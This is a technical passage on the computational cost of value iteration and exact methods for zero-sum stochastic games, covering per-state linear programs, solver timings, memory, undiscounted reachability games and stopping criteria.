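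Another test removes dominated actions. One row dominates another if its entry is at least as large in every column, and the maximiser can then drop the dominated row without lowering the value. The minimiser can likewise drop a column if another column's entry is at least as small in every row. Each removal may make others possible, and a large table sometimes shrinks to two rows and two columns, or to a single entry. Dropping a row that ties with the dominating row in some columns may lose some optimal strategies, but at least one remains.

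The test misses some useless actions. Row 3 in the example is never played, but its payoff in column 2 is higher than that of either other row, so nothing dominates it. The test also compares only single rows, so it does not detect dominance by a mixture. If the example had a fourth row with a payoff of 2.1 in both columns, no single row would dominate it, although the mixture of rows 1 and 2 earns 2.4 in both. Finding the best mixture for such a comparison requires solving another linear program, so the extra test is rarely worthwhile.

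In a stochastic game the entries include continuation values, which change from sweep to sweep. An action with a worse immediate payoff that leads to a better state can look dominated in the first sweep and be essential later, so one should repeat the dominance test in every sweep instead of deleting the action permanently. Permanent deletion requires an argument that holds for all the value estimates that can arise. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (2024), which models a military campaign as a stochastic game, gives such an argument by deriving properties of the equilibrium that shrink the sets of states and actions before the sweeps begin.

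### One program compared with one maximum

In a Markov decision process, the value of each table is the largest of A numbers, which takes A − 1 comparisons to find. With two active players, the same step requires a search over mixed strategies. Littman illustrates why in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a game of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid in which each player has five actions. A defender in the attacker's way can block any fixed choice indefinitely, so the attacker must choose randomly between standing still and moving south to guarantee an opening. Littman's learning algorithm solves a linear program after every move, for a million moves, and he calls the use of linear programming in the innermost loop "somewhat problematic" because of the computation it requires.

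Badger and colleagues give a bound on this cost for interior-point methods, a family of solvers that approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible region. To solve one matrix game to accuracy δ, they take

O( (A+B)^1.5 A² log(1/δ) )

arithmetic operations, where O(…) leaves out a constant factor. The bound combines the number of steps with the work per step. An interior-point method needs on the order of √(A+B) steps to gain each further digit of accuracy, which accounts for a factor of (A+B)^0.5 and the logarithm. In each step it builds and solves a system of A linear equations. Building the system takes up to A² operations for each of the A+B inequalities, which gives the remaining factor of (A+B)A². Solving it takes about A³ operations, which is no more than that.

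The table shows how the bound grows when both players have the same number of actions. The last column leaves out the constant and the logarithm, so it shows relative growth rather than running time.

| Actions per player | Comparisons for a one-player maximum | Entries in the two-player table | (A+B)^1.5 A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | 791 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8,944 |
| 20 | 19 | 400 | 101,193 |

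Doubling each player's number of actions multiplies the bound by about 11. Requiring more accuracy increases it much less. A 0.01-equilibrium requires a far smaller solver error at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, but the logarithm rises only from 11 to 16.

Badger and colleagues assume that A is at least B, which makes the minimiser's program the better one to solve because it has only B variables. The same count then gives B² in place of A², and the dual variables still supply the maximiser's strategy. The difference can be large in team games. In the pursuit games of Kumar and colleagues, each agent can stay in place or move to a neighbouring point, so three pursuers at crossroads have 5³ = 125 joint actions and a single evader has 5. By this count, solving the program with 5 variables takes 1/625 as much computation as solving the one with 125. Choosing the smaller program helps less when both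 teams are large, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that solving a program at every state of the full team game is computationally prohibitive.

### Simplex and interior-point methods on many small tables

*Zero-Sum Semi-Markov Games with State-Action-Dependent Discount Factors* (2021), which extends value iteration to games where rounds have random lengths, lists the simplex method and interior-point methods as options for solving the linear program at each state. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. In the three-row example, it could start with row 2 alone, which guarantees 2 because column 1 is the worst reply. Row 1 yields 4 against column 1, so the method shifts probability from row 2 to row 1 until column 2 becomes equally bad, which happens when row 1 has probability 1/5 and the guarantee is 2.4. The dual variables are now 3/5 and 2/5. Row 3 yields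 only 1.6 against that mixture of columns, so no further move helps and the method stops.

Each such move, called a pivot, updates a table of about (A+1)(B+1) numbers. The number of pivots is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints, although mathematicians have built linear programs on which standard versions of the simplex method need exponentially many. Interior-point methods avoid this worst case and are often faster on large programs. With only a handful of actions, the simplex method normally takes less work, because it needs a few pivots, while an interior-point method needs a dozen or more steps that each build and solve a system of equations. The simplex method also ends at a corner, up to rounding, where actions that the optimal strategy does not use have probability 0. An interior-point method stops near the optimum and typically leaves small positive probabilities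 on those actions.

The linear programs are so small that the overhead of calling the solver can take up much of the running time. On each call, a general-purpose package checks the input, allocates memory and tries to simplify the problem, which may take longer than the pivots. Passing many tables to the solver at once therefore helps. The implementation in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) has a routine that takes a batch of matrix games and returns their values and both players' strategies. A program can also first solve tables with saddle points and two-by-two tables directly, then send only the rest to the solver.

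### Reusing the last sweep's solution

The program at a given state changes little from one sweep to the next, especially late in the computation. Littman saw this as a reason to try iterative methods, which can start from an earlier solution.

For the simplex method, it is more useful to keep the basis (the list of constraints that held with equality) than the probabilities. In the earlier two-state example, the probabilities change from sweep to sweep, but both rows and both columns are always in use, so the same formula gives the answer every time. Hansen and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a basis stays optimal, as a set of inequalities in the table's entries. To check them, one solves the old basis's equations with the new entries, then tests whether all probabilities are nonnegative and whether any unused row or column would be a better choice. If the old basis passes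 both tests, the new solution needs no pivots.

In the three-row example, suppose only the entry in row 3 and column 2 changes. Against the minimiser's mixture, row 3 has an expected payoff of 2/5 of that entry, so the old basis remains optimal until the entry rises from 4 to 6. In general, if the table built from the true values has a single optimal basis and satisfies all its other inequalities strictly, the basis stops changing after finitely many sweeps. From then on, each matrix game can be solved as a system of linear equations.

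If the check fails but no entry has changed by more than d, the new value is still within d of the old one, so a solver can start its search in that range. Interior-point methods benefit less than the simplex method, because they need a starting point well inside the feasible region and the old optimum lies on its edge. For tiny tables, both methods save little, since a fresh solve takes few pivots and the sweep must still build the new table.

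### Several optimal strategies at one state

When the entry in row 3 and column 2 of the example is exactly 6, the maximiser has two optimal strategies at corners of the feasible region. One plays rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the other plays rows 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Both guarantee 2.4, and so does any mixture of them. At 5.99 only the first is optimal, and at 6.01 the only optimal strategy is very close to the second. A tiny change in a continuation value can therefore move most of the optimal strategy's probability to other rows while hardly changing the game's value.

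Having several optimal strategies at a state does not affect value iteration, because it passes only the values to the next iteration. But the strategies may keep changing after the values have settled, so their movement is a poor stopping test. Two solvers can also return different strategies for the same table, since the simplex method picks a corner of the optimal set while interior-point methods tend towards its middle.

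Ties are more serious for faster methods that use the strategies to compute the next values. Badger and colleagues give a three-state example in which a tie causes a method published by Filar and Tolwinski in 1991 to fail. In the first state, the minimiser has two actions with the same immediate payoff. One leads to a state where the minimiser pays 1/2 every round forever, and the other to a state where the minimiser receives 1/2 every round forever. If all estimates start at zero, the two actions tie. Filar and Tolwinski's method computes the long-run payoffs of the strategies the solver returns, then looks for a step towards those payoffs that reduces the sum of the squared changes a further sweep would make. If the solver returns the action that leads to paying, no such step exists and the search never ends. Value iteration does not fail on this game, because its second sweep distinguishes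 the two actions.

### Small errors in the solver

Solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when their constraints hold to within a tolerance, so the returned probabilities may be slightly negative or add up to slightly more than 1. Setting the negative ones to 0 and rescaling the rest corrects this, but the strategy's guarantee then differs slightly from the solver's z. Recomputing the guarantee from the table is safer. The lowest column payoff against x is a lower bound on the value, and the highest row payoff against y is an upper bound. Apart from rounding in this calculation, the gap between the two bounds limits the error, however the solver arrived at x and y.

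Discounting magnifies the solver's remaining error, so even a strict-looking tolerance may be too loose for the stopping test. With γ = 0.99 and a solver error of up to 0.000001, the analysis by Badger and colleagues guarantees only that the measured residual falls to about 0.0004, but a 0.01-equilibrium requires a residual of about 0.00005.

The solver also loses precision when values are large but differ only slightly. At γ = 0.99, payoffs of around 1 can lead to continuation values of around 100, while the choice between two actions may depend on a difference in the fifth decimal place. Subtracting the table's smallest entry from every entry before solving lets the solver work with the differences directly.

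Deleting small probabilities can do more harm than their size suggests. If payoffs are at most 1 in size, moving a total probability of 0.000001 in every state to other actions can cost a player up to 0.02 at γ = 0.99, because both the range of the entries and the number of rounds that matter grow like 1/(1−γ). This bound does not apply without discounting. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) studies undiscounted games in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. It gives examples with only three states where near-optimal play requires probabilities exponentially small in the number of actions. In a single matrix game, the smallest probability that near-optimal play requires shrinks only with the logarithm of that number.

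## What the whole computation costs

In every sweep, value iteration builds a table of payoffs at each state and then solves it. The cost of the whole run is therefore

number of sweeps × number of states × (cost of building one table + cost of solving it).

The number of sweeps depends on γ and the required accuracy, and the computation needed to solve a table depends on the number of actions. The computation needed to build a table can also depend on the number of states, because each entry contains an average over the states that may come next.

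### The cost of one sweep

To fill in one entry, a program multiplies the probability of each next state by that state's estimated value and adds up the results. If it goes through all S states each time, a table with A rows and B columns takes about SAB multiplications, and the tables for all S states take S²AB. Badger and colleagues add the cost of the linear programs and obtain

O( S²AB + S(A+B)^1.5 A² log(1/δ) )

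operations per sweep, where δ is the accuracy to which the solver computes each matrix game and A is at least B.

In a game with dense transitions, a typical pair of actions can lead to a large share of all states. The building term then grows with the square of S and the solving term only in proportion to S, so building takes more operations once S is large enough. With five actions per player and log(1/δ) at about 12, the bound allows about 9,500 operations for solving one table and building it takes 25S, so building overtakes solving at about 380 states. With ten actions per player, this happens at about 1,070 states. The bound leaves out constant factors, so real programs may cross over at quite different sizes.

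In many large games, each pair of actions leads to only a few states, so a program can store only the probabilities above 0. If no pair of actions leads to more than m states, building all the tables takes at most mSAB multiplications instead of S²AB. With m = 4 and five actions per player, building one table takes at most 100 multiplications, while solving it takes 9,500 operations. Neither number depends on how many states the game has. The number of operations in a sweep therefore grows in proportion to S, and most of them are used to solve linear programs.

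### States, actions and the discount factor

A run can require a lot of computation because the game has many states, the players have many actions, or γ is close to 1. The table shows how each factor affects the parts of the total.

| Change | Sweeps | Building per sweep, few next states | Building per sweep, dense | Solving per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many states | same | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
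| Twice as many actions for each player | same | × 4 | × 4 | × 11 |
| Half the distance between γ and 1 | slightly over × 2 | same | same | slightly more |

The last entry reflects the more accurate solver that a higher γ requires.

A game can have one of these problems without the others. With three states, two actions per player, payoffs of at most 1 and γ = 0.99999, the sweep formula gives about 1.6 million sweeps for an error of 0.01. Each sweep applies the two-by-two formula only three times, so a laptop finishes the run in seconds. With a billion states and γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps are enough for the same accuracy, but they require solving 66 billion matrix games.

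### Why the number of states becomes so large

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if the amount of computation it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For a fixed γ, value iteration is efficient in this sense when the input is a flat game, because the amount of computation grows at most with the square of S, and the flat list of transitions is at least as long as S.

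However, people usually describe a game piece by piece. Each new piece multiplies the number of states, as the lamp does in the chase example, so a game with k pieces, each with n possible conditions, has nᵏ states. The cost is polynomial in the number of states, so it grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

In the military campaigns of *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, a piece is an objective, such as an airport or a mountain pass, that one side or the other controls. Ten objectives give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and 22 give 4,194,304. In the pursuit games of Kumar and colleagues, a piece is an agent, and its condition is its position on a graph. Each new agent multiplies the number of states by the number of points on the graph and enlarges the linear programs. Kumar and colleagues compute exact solutions only for one or two pursuers against one evader, and use those solutions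 to guide a tree search in larger games.

Other ways of enlarging a game add less computation. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports the sizes of several models with simultaneous moves. In a model of two robots on a square grid, the number of states grows roughly with the fourth power of the side length, from 226 on a 4-by-4 grid to 330,626 on a 24-by-24 grid. In a model of investors in a futures market, growth is linear, with each year beyond the first adding 571,824 states. A model of the Aloha protocol, in which users share a radio channel, grows much faster. Raising one limit in the protocol from 2 to 6 increases the number of states from 5,111 to 3,334,681, with each increase of 1 multiplying it by between four and six.

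### A pursuit game on a small grid

In a pursuit game on a 7 by 7 grid, each agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square, so it has up to five moves. The pursuers win 1 if one of them catches the evader and lose 1 if the evader reaches an exit, and the game then ends. All values therefore lie between −1 and 1. A state records the square of every agent, which gives 49² states with one pursuer, 49³ with two and 49⁵ with four.

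Starting from zeros, no estimate is wrong by more than 1. With γ = 0.95, the error after k sweeps is at most 0.95ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 after 90 sweeps. Suppose building and solving each table takes one millisecond. The table below shows the total running time for this discount factor and for γ = 0.99, which requires 459 sweeps.

| Pursuers | States | Linear programs in 90 sweeps | Time at γ = 0.95 | Time at γ = 0.99 |
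|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,401 | 216,090 | 3.6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 117,649 | 10.6 million | 2.9 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 5,764,801 | 519 million | 6.0 days | 31 days |
| 4 | 282,475,249 | 25.4 billion | 294 days | 4.1 years |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the time by about 5, while adding a pursuer multiplies it by 49. Enlarging the board also increases the number of states by a larger factor when there are more agents. Going from a 7-by-7 grid to a 9-by-9 grid multiplies the number of states by 2.7 with one pursuer and by 12 with four.

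The counts include positions where a pursuer is already on the evader's square, which need no linear program. Even with four pursuers, these are only 8 percent of the total. On the other hand, guaranteeing a 0.01-equilibrium at γ = 0.95 takes 161 sweeps instead of 90, by the earlier bound for strategies.

The assumption of one millisecond is also optimistic for larger teams. Four pursuers have up to 5⁴ = 625 joint moves, so the largest tables have 625 rows and 5 columns instead of 5 of each. Even if the solver always uses the program with only five variables, the bound for interior-point methods is about 500 times (63^1.5) as high as with one pursuer. If real solving times grew by that factor, the run at γ = 0.95 would take about 400 years.

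A thousand processors that shared the work perfectly would reduce 294 days to about 7 hours. But adding two more agents would multiply the number of states by 2,401, which would more than cancel the thousandfold gain in speed.

### Memory

On this grid, an agent has five possible moves on each of the 25 inner squares, four on each of the 20 edge squares that aren't corners, and three on each of the 4 corners, which makes 217 combinations of a square and a move. With n agents, the payoff tables of all states together have 217ⁿ entries, one for each way to choose a square and a move for every agent. The next table is based on 8 bytes per number.

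| Pursuers | Old and new lists of values | All payoff tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 kilobytes | 0.4 megabytes |
| 2 | 1.9 megabytes | 82 megabytes |
| 3 | 92 megabytes | 18 gigabytes |
| 4 | 4.5 gigabytes | 3.8 terabytes |

The entries of the payoff tables change in every sweep, so a program can build one table, solve it and reuse the space for the next state. It then needs memory for two lists of values and one table, plus a way to find the next states. If it works these out from the rules of movement as needed, a game with four pursuers fits in the memory of an ordinary computer. If it stores them, even the game without random slips needs one next state for each entry of every table, or about 1.9 terabytes at 4 bytes each.

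A dense list of transitions needs far more space, because it contains a probability for every next state, including the impossible ones. It takes 0.9 gigabytes with one pursuer and 9.6 terabytes with two.

The strategies also take up space. With four pursuers, a full list of the team's probabilities has 109 billion entries and takes up 869 gigabytes. But since the evader never has more than five moves, the team has an optimal mixture of at most five joint moves in each state. Storing only the probabilities of those moves, with a 2-byte label for each move, takes about 14 gigabytes.

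Value iteration can run out of memory even on games of modest size. In *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, a campaign with 14 objectives has 16,384 states and up to 72 actions per player, and its transition probabilities did not fit on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each side has three commanders who can each order one attack, so a round can include six battles and lead to 2⁶ = 64 states. Storing only the nonzero probabilities could therefore still mean storing up to 5.4 billion numbers, which take 43 gigabytes. The campaign became solvable only after the study proved that play could reach at most 2,304 of the states and that each player needed at most 16 actions.

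### Running times of real solvers

Researchers in verification, who check whether a system meets its specification, have published times for much larger games. Many of them use PRISM-games. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that the tool first builds the whole flat game from the user's description. For games with simultaneous moves, it stores the transitions in sparse matrices, which leave out the zeros, and solves the zero-sum matrix games with the linear programming library LPSolve.

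The tests in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* ran on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 16 gigabytes of memory for the program. The warfare study used Python and the commercial solver Gurobi on a single thread of a 2.6 GHz Intel i7 laptop processor. The table compares some of their results. For PRISM-games, the time covers the numerical part of the analysis, and the sweep count includes both of the successive value iteration runs that the tool needs for this type of question. The last column gives the time per state per sweep.

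| Game | States | Largest table | Sweeps | Time | Time per state and sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 8-by-8 grid | 3,970 | 3 × 3 | 29 | 4.1 seconds | 0.036 ms |
| Two robots, 24-by-24 grid | 330,626 | 3 × 3 | 67 | 12 minutes | 0.034 ms |
| Futures market, 12 months | 257,301 | 8 × 2 | 52 | 1.5 minutes | 0.007 ms |
| Futures market, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 8 × 2 | 195 | 46 minutes | 0.007 ms |
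| Campaign, 10 objectives | 1,024 | 16 × 16 | 102 | 17 minutes | 10 ms |
| Campaign, 22 objectives, reduced | 51,200 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.9 hours | 6.5 ms |

Within each PRISM-games model, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states times the number of sweeps, as the cost formula predicts for games with few next states. From the smaller to the larger robot grid, this product grows by a factor of 192 and the running time by a factor of 182. For the futures market, the factors are 29 and 30.

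The differences between the models come largely from the size of their tables. In the 48-month market model, the investor has 1.7 actions on average and the opponent 1.3, so in many states at least one side has no choice and there is no game to solve. The campaigns have much larger tables. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Python and the overhead of calling a general-purpose solver for each small linear program. This overhead also hides part of the effect of larger tables. Among the reduced campaigns, the time per state and sweep rises 14-fold as the maximum number of actions rises from 4 to 32, whereas the bound for interior-point methods allows a factor of about 1,400.

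Both studies provide evidence that solving the tables takes longer than building them in games with few next states. In the tests of PRISM-games, matrix games took most of the time. The 24-by-24 robot model has 23 million transitions, so building all its tables takes about 23 million multiplications. These take a fraction of a second, while a whole sweep takes 11 seconds. The warfare study also includes a version of value iteration that checks each table for a saddle point and removes dominated actions before calling the solver. For the campaign with 10 objectives, this reduced the time from 1,048 seconds to 74. Both versions build the same tables, so linear programs must have taken at least 93 percent of the original time.

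A game with more states does not necessarily need more sweeps. The campaigns all use γ = 0.9, and the smallest, with 64 states, took 96 sweeps, while the largest took 64 sweeps. The robot and market games have no discounting, and they need more sweeps as the model grows, partly because the effect of a distant goal has to spread across the grid one step at a time.

Badger and colleagues measured running times for random games with dense transitions, in which the number of possible next states is a fixed share of all states. Value iteration was the slowest method they tested, with a median time of 3.4 seconds for games with 20 to 100 states and 253 seconds for games with 200 to 1,000. Ten times as many states thus took about 74 times as long. The discount factors account for part of this increase, since they went up to 0.99 in the smaller games and 0.999 in the larger ones, but the S² term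 should also lead to an increase well above tenfold.

The largest model in the tests of PRISM-games was the Aloha model, with 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions. Every analysis finished in under two hours, including the searches for equilibria of general-sum games. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the tool to games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and computes the value under the worst probabilities for the maximiser. He and Parker report that this takes about as long as solving ordinary zero-sum games, even on large benchmarks. That fits the other evidence on which steps take the most time, since the uncertainty makes each matrix entry harder to compute but does not require solving more matrix games.

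The values computed in the timed runs on undiscounted games have a weaker accuracy guarantee than those for the campaigns. PRISM-games stops when successive estimates are close. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) points out that without discounting, the result can then be arbitrarily far from the true value. A short running time may therefore be partly due to stopping before the estimate is accurate.

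If each state took 0.034 milliseconds per sweep, as in the robot model, the pursuit game with γ = 0.95 would take about 6 minutes with two pursuers, 5 hours with three and 10 days with four. These estimates assume that a table with 625 rows takes no longer to solve than one with three. With four pursuers, a tool that builds the whole game in advance would also need over a hundred times the 16 gigabytes used in the tests just to store the next states.

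## Games without discounting, and exact solutions

The guarantees for value iteration hold because each sweep shrinks the distance between two lists of values by a factor of γ. When γ is 1, this shrinkage is no longer guaranteed, and the total payoff may not be finite, since a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to infinity. Undiscounted games therefore need another way to turn a stream of payoffs into one number. One option is the long-run average payoff per round. Another, used in reachability games, is to give the maximiser a payoff of 1 if play ever reaches a target state and 0 otherwise, so that the expected payoff is the probability of reaching the target.

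### What fails when γ reaches 1

In a reachability game the target has value 1, and the tables at all other states contain only continuation values. Without discounting, a sweep cannot move two lists of values further apart, but it may not bring them closer together, so the contraction bound weakens to ‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ ‖v − w‖. The error bound no longer applies because it divides the residual by 1−γ, which is now 0.

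A snowball fight from Grobelna and colleagues shows the consequences. The maximiser hides behind a rock and wants to get home dry, and the minimiser has one snowball. In each round the maximiser hides or runs while the minimiser throws or waits. A throw hits a running maximiser, but a throw at the rock wastes the snowball and lets the maximiser walk home. If the maximiser runs while the minimiser waits, there are three equally likely outcomes: the maximiser gets home, slips and gets wet, or ends up back behind the rock. If v is the estimate for the state behind the rock, the table there is

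| | Throw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 0 | 1/3 + v/3 |
| **Hide** | 1 | v |

The value of this game is 1/2. A minimiser who always waits limits the maximiser to at most 1/2, because a run that ends is equally likely to end at home or in the snow. A maximiser who runs with probability 1/4 in every round guarantees at least 1/2, because a throw then misses with probability 3/4.

For any v between 1/2 and 1, in each column hiding is at least as good as running, so the maximiser hides, the minimiser waits, and the table has value v. Every number from 1/2 to 1 is therefore a fixed point of the sweep. At v = 0.9, for example, the residual is 0 but the error is 0.4.

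The true value is the smallest of these fixed points, as it is in every reachability game. Value iteration therefore converges to it when started from 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. After k sweeps, the estimate for a state is the highest probability of reaching the target within k rounds that the maximiser can guarantee from that state. These estimates rise towards the true value, but the size of the last change no longer bounds the remaining error.

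### Estimates that settle far from the value

If the maximiser never slips, running while the minimiser waits always succeeds, and the value is 1. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger use this version in *Beyond Optimality* (2026) to show that the maximiser may have no optimal strategy in a reachability game. Running with probability ε in each round guarantees 1−ε, but no strategy guarantees 1.

A sweep now replaces v by 1/(2−v). Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, after k sweeps, k/(k+1). The error is then 1/(k+1), while the last change is 1/(k(k+1)), which is close to the square of the error. After 1,000 sweeps, the last change is below a millionth, but the error is still about a thousandth.

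The same game can be described as a guessing game. The minimiser secretly picks a number from 1 to m, and the maximiser guesses it. A correct guess wins, a guess that is too high loses, and a guess that is too low leads to another round with a new number. With m = 2, guessing 1 corresponds to hiding and guessing 2 to running. The value is 1 for every m. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, show that a sweep replaces v by

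1 / (1 + (1−v) + (1−v)² + … + (1−v)ᵐ⁻¹).

The next table follows from this rule, with a start from 0.

| Numbers to choose from | Sweeps until a change is below 0.000001 | Estimate at that point | Sweeps to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 99 |
| 5 | about 16,000 | 0.936 | about 25 million |
| 10 | about 30,000 | 0.741 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | about 29,000 | 0.480 | about 5 × 10³⁶ |

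With 20 numbers, a value iteration program that stops when the change between iterations falls below a millionth returns 0.48 for a game whose value is 1, even though the game has only one state in which the outcome is still open.

Value iteration converges slowly here because the maximiser needs many rounds to win with high probability. To win with probability 1−ε, the maximiser must guess above the hidden number only about ε times as often as it guesses correctly, whichever number the minimiser has picked. Each number therefore gets roughly ε times the probability of the one below it, and m gets at most εᵐ⁻¹. If the minimiser always picks m, the game lasts about 1/εᵐ⁻¹ rounds on average. The estimate after k sweeps is the value of the game with a deadline of k rounds, so it stays low until k is about 1/εᵐ⁻¹.

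### Doubly exponential convergence

In the full family of games, which Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen call Generalized Purgatory, the maximiser has to guess correctly N times in a row. A guess that is too high still loses the whole game, and one that is too low sends the maximiser back to the beginning. The game has N undecided states, one for each number of correct guesses so far, plus a winning and a losing state. Its value is again 1. For even N from 4 upwards, Hansen and colleagues prove that after fewer than

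2^(m^(N/2))

sweeps, the estimate for the first state is still at most 3/m^(N/2). The number of sweeps is doubly exponential in N, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. With four rounds and ten numbers, the estimate stays at or below 0.03 for the first 2¹⁰⁰ sweeps, or about 10³⁰. At a million sweeps per second, these would take 40 quadrillion years.

No reachability game is much worse than this, since Hansen and colleagues also prove that (1/ε)^(m^O(N)) sweeps always bring the error below ε. For turn-based games, they cite an earlier result by Condon that the number of sweeps can be exponential in N. Simultaneous moves add the second exponential because they can force a player to use extremely small probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues note that good play in Purgatory requires probabilities as small as 1/2^(m^(N/3)) when N is large. They also construct a version in which chance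 decides before each attempt who has to guess, and both players need such probabilities.

The link between slow convergence and tiny probabilities holds more generally. Suppose the maximiser has a stationary strategy that guarantees every state's value to within ε and never uses a positive probability below 1/L. From any state where the minimiser cannot rule out a win, this strategy reaches the target within N rounds with probability at least 1/Lᴺ. The chance that the outcome is still open after cNLᴺ rounds is therefore at most e⁻ᶜ, and the estimates after cNLᴺ sweeps are within ε + e⁻ᶜ of the true values.

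The effect already appears in small games. Hansen and colleagues ran 100 million iterations of policy iteration on the game with seven rounds and two numbers, and the estimate reached 0.248. Policy iteration improves a strategy instead of a list of values, and its estimate is always at least as good as value iteration's after the same number of iterations. A strategy that guarantees 0.9 in this game has probabilities that take about 64 decimal digits to write down.

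### Bounds from both sides

These results describe the worst case, and value iteration converges much sooner on many games. To stop early with a guarantee, a program can try running value iteration from above as well as from below, as in discounted games. The upper run starts from 1 in every state except those where the maximiser has no chance of winning. But in the snowball fight with slipping, it stays at 1 forever because 1 is a fixed point.

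The problem is caused by end components, which are sets of states where the two players could together keep play forever, moving between any two states in the set. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper run converges if the only end components consist of states that are already won or lost. Otherwise, an estimate can stay too high because it depends on itself. Hiding is estimated to be worth 1 because it leads back to the same state, whose estimate is 1, even though a maximiser who hides forever never gets home.

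Their algorithm corrects the upper estimates after each sweep, a step they call deflating:

1. Find the largest end components in which, at every state, the maximiser's best-looking mixture beats every mixture that is sure to leave, while the minimiser has a reply that keeps play inside.
2. At each state of such a component, build a smaller table from the maximiser's actions that can lead out and the minimiser's replies that trap play inside. Its value is the state's exit value.
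3. Lower every estimate in the component to the best exit value of any of its states, unless the estimate is already lower.
4. Set aside the states with the best exit and repeat the procedure on the remaining ones, since the minimiser may be able to stop play from reaching that exit.

Running is the only action that lets the maximiser leave the rock, and waiting is the minimiser's reply that keeps a hiding maximiser there. The smaller table therefore has a single entry, 1/3 + u/3, where u is the upper estimate. The algorithm can ignore the throw because the maximiser can run with so small a probability that throwing almost always wastes the snowball.

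| Sweep | Lower estimate | Upper estimate, uncorrected | Upper estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 9 | 0.493 | 1 | 0.500 |

After nine sweeps the bounds are less than 0.01 apart, so either is accurate to within 0.01. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the corrected bounds meet in every reachability game. The result also covers safety games, in which a player tries to stay within a set of states, because the opponent is then trying to reach a state outside that set.

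An earlier criterion, from 2009, could produce supposed upper bounds that were below the true value. Another, from 2019, treated leaving an end component as a property of single actions, and its bounds did not always converge. When players move simultaneously, whether play leaves depends on both players' mixed strategies, and strategies under which play leaves can be arbitrarily close to one under which it stays.

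Deflating does not help in the worst case. In the Purgatory games, the upper estimate is correct from the start, but the lower estimate still takes doubly exponentially many sweeps to reach it. Grobelna and colleagues leave an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work.

### Long-run averages

For games with long-run average payoffs, Mertens and Neyman proved that a value exists and equals the limit of 1−γ times the discounted value as γ approaches 1. Players may need to remember past play to come close to this value, so even the best stationary strategies can fall well short of it.

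One could approximate the value by solving a discounted game with γ close to 1. Oliu-Barton (2019), in *New algorithms for solving stochastic games*, calculates how close is enough. For a game with three states, two actions per player, and payoffs and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1, his bound requires 1−γ to be at most 2⁻¹¹²⁸, or about 10⁻³⁴⁰, for an accuracy of 0.01. Value iteration would then need more than 10³⁴⁰ sweeps to guarantee this accuracy. Most games don't need γ to be this close to 1, but Oliu-Barton derives from the Purgatory results that the number of binary digits in 1−γ must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of states.

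### What an exact answer looks like

Another approach is to avoid iteration and solve Shapley's equations exactly. It would be convenient to put all states into one linear program, with the values and the maximiser's probabilities as unknowns. The constraint for state s and column b would be

Σ x(s,a) ( r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) v(s′) ) ≥ v(s),

where the first sum runs over the rows a and the second over the next states s′. This constraint is not linear, because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. No reformulation as a linear program over the game's data can work in general, because its optimum would be rational and the value of the two-state example is not. Only special classes of games escape this problem.

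An exact algorithm can instead return a polynomial with integer coefficients and an interval that contains exactly one of its roots. For the two-state example, 3v² + 8v − 12 and the interval from 1 to 2 identify the value. Hansen and colleagues prove in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* that with S states and m actions per player, the value of a discounted game is a root of a polynomial of degree at most (2m+5)^S. They also show that some games need degree m^(S−1), which is 19,683 for ten states and three actions. Writing down the polynomial can therefore take time exponential in the number of states.

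### Guessing one state's value at a time

The algorithm in that paper is a recursive bisection. It guesses the value of one state and has the game end there with that value as the payoff. It solves the remaining game, which has one state fewer, in the same way, then uses the resulting values to build the table at the removed state. The guess was too low if the table's value is above it, and too high if the table's value is below it. Each comparison halves the interval containing the state's value, which gives one more binary digit.

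In the two-state example, state 2 is worth 0, so we only need to guess the value of state 1. A guess of 1 gives a table with value 1.05, so the true value is above 1. A guess of 1.5 gives 1.19, so the true value is below 1.5. The next guess, 1.25, gives 1.12 and is also too high.

The smaller games usually have irrational values too, so the algorithm must approximate them. To ensure that it still decides each comparison correctly, Hansen and colleagues prove lower bounds on the distance between a game's value and a guess when the two differ. Once the approximation of the final value is close enough, a standard method recovers the value's polynomial.

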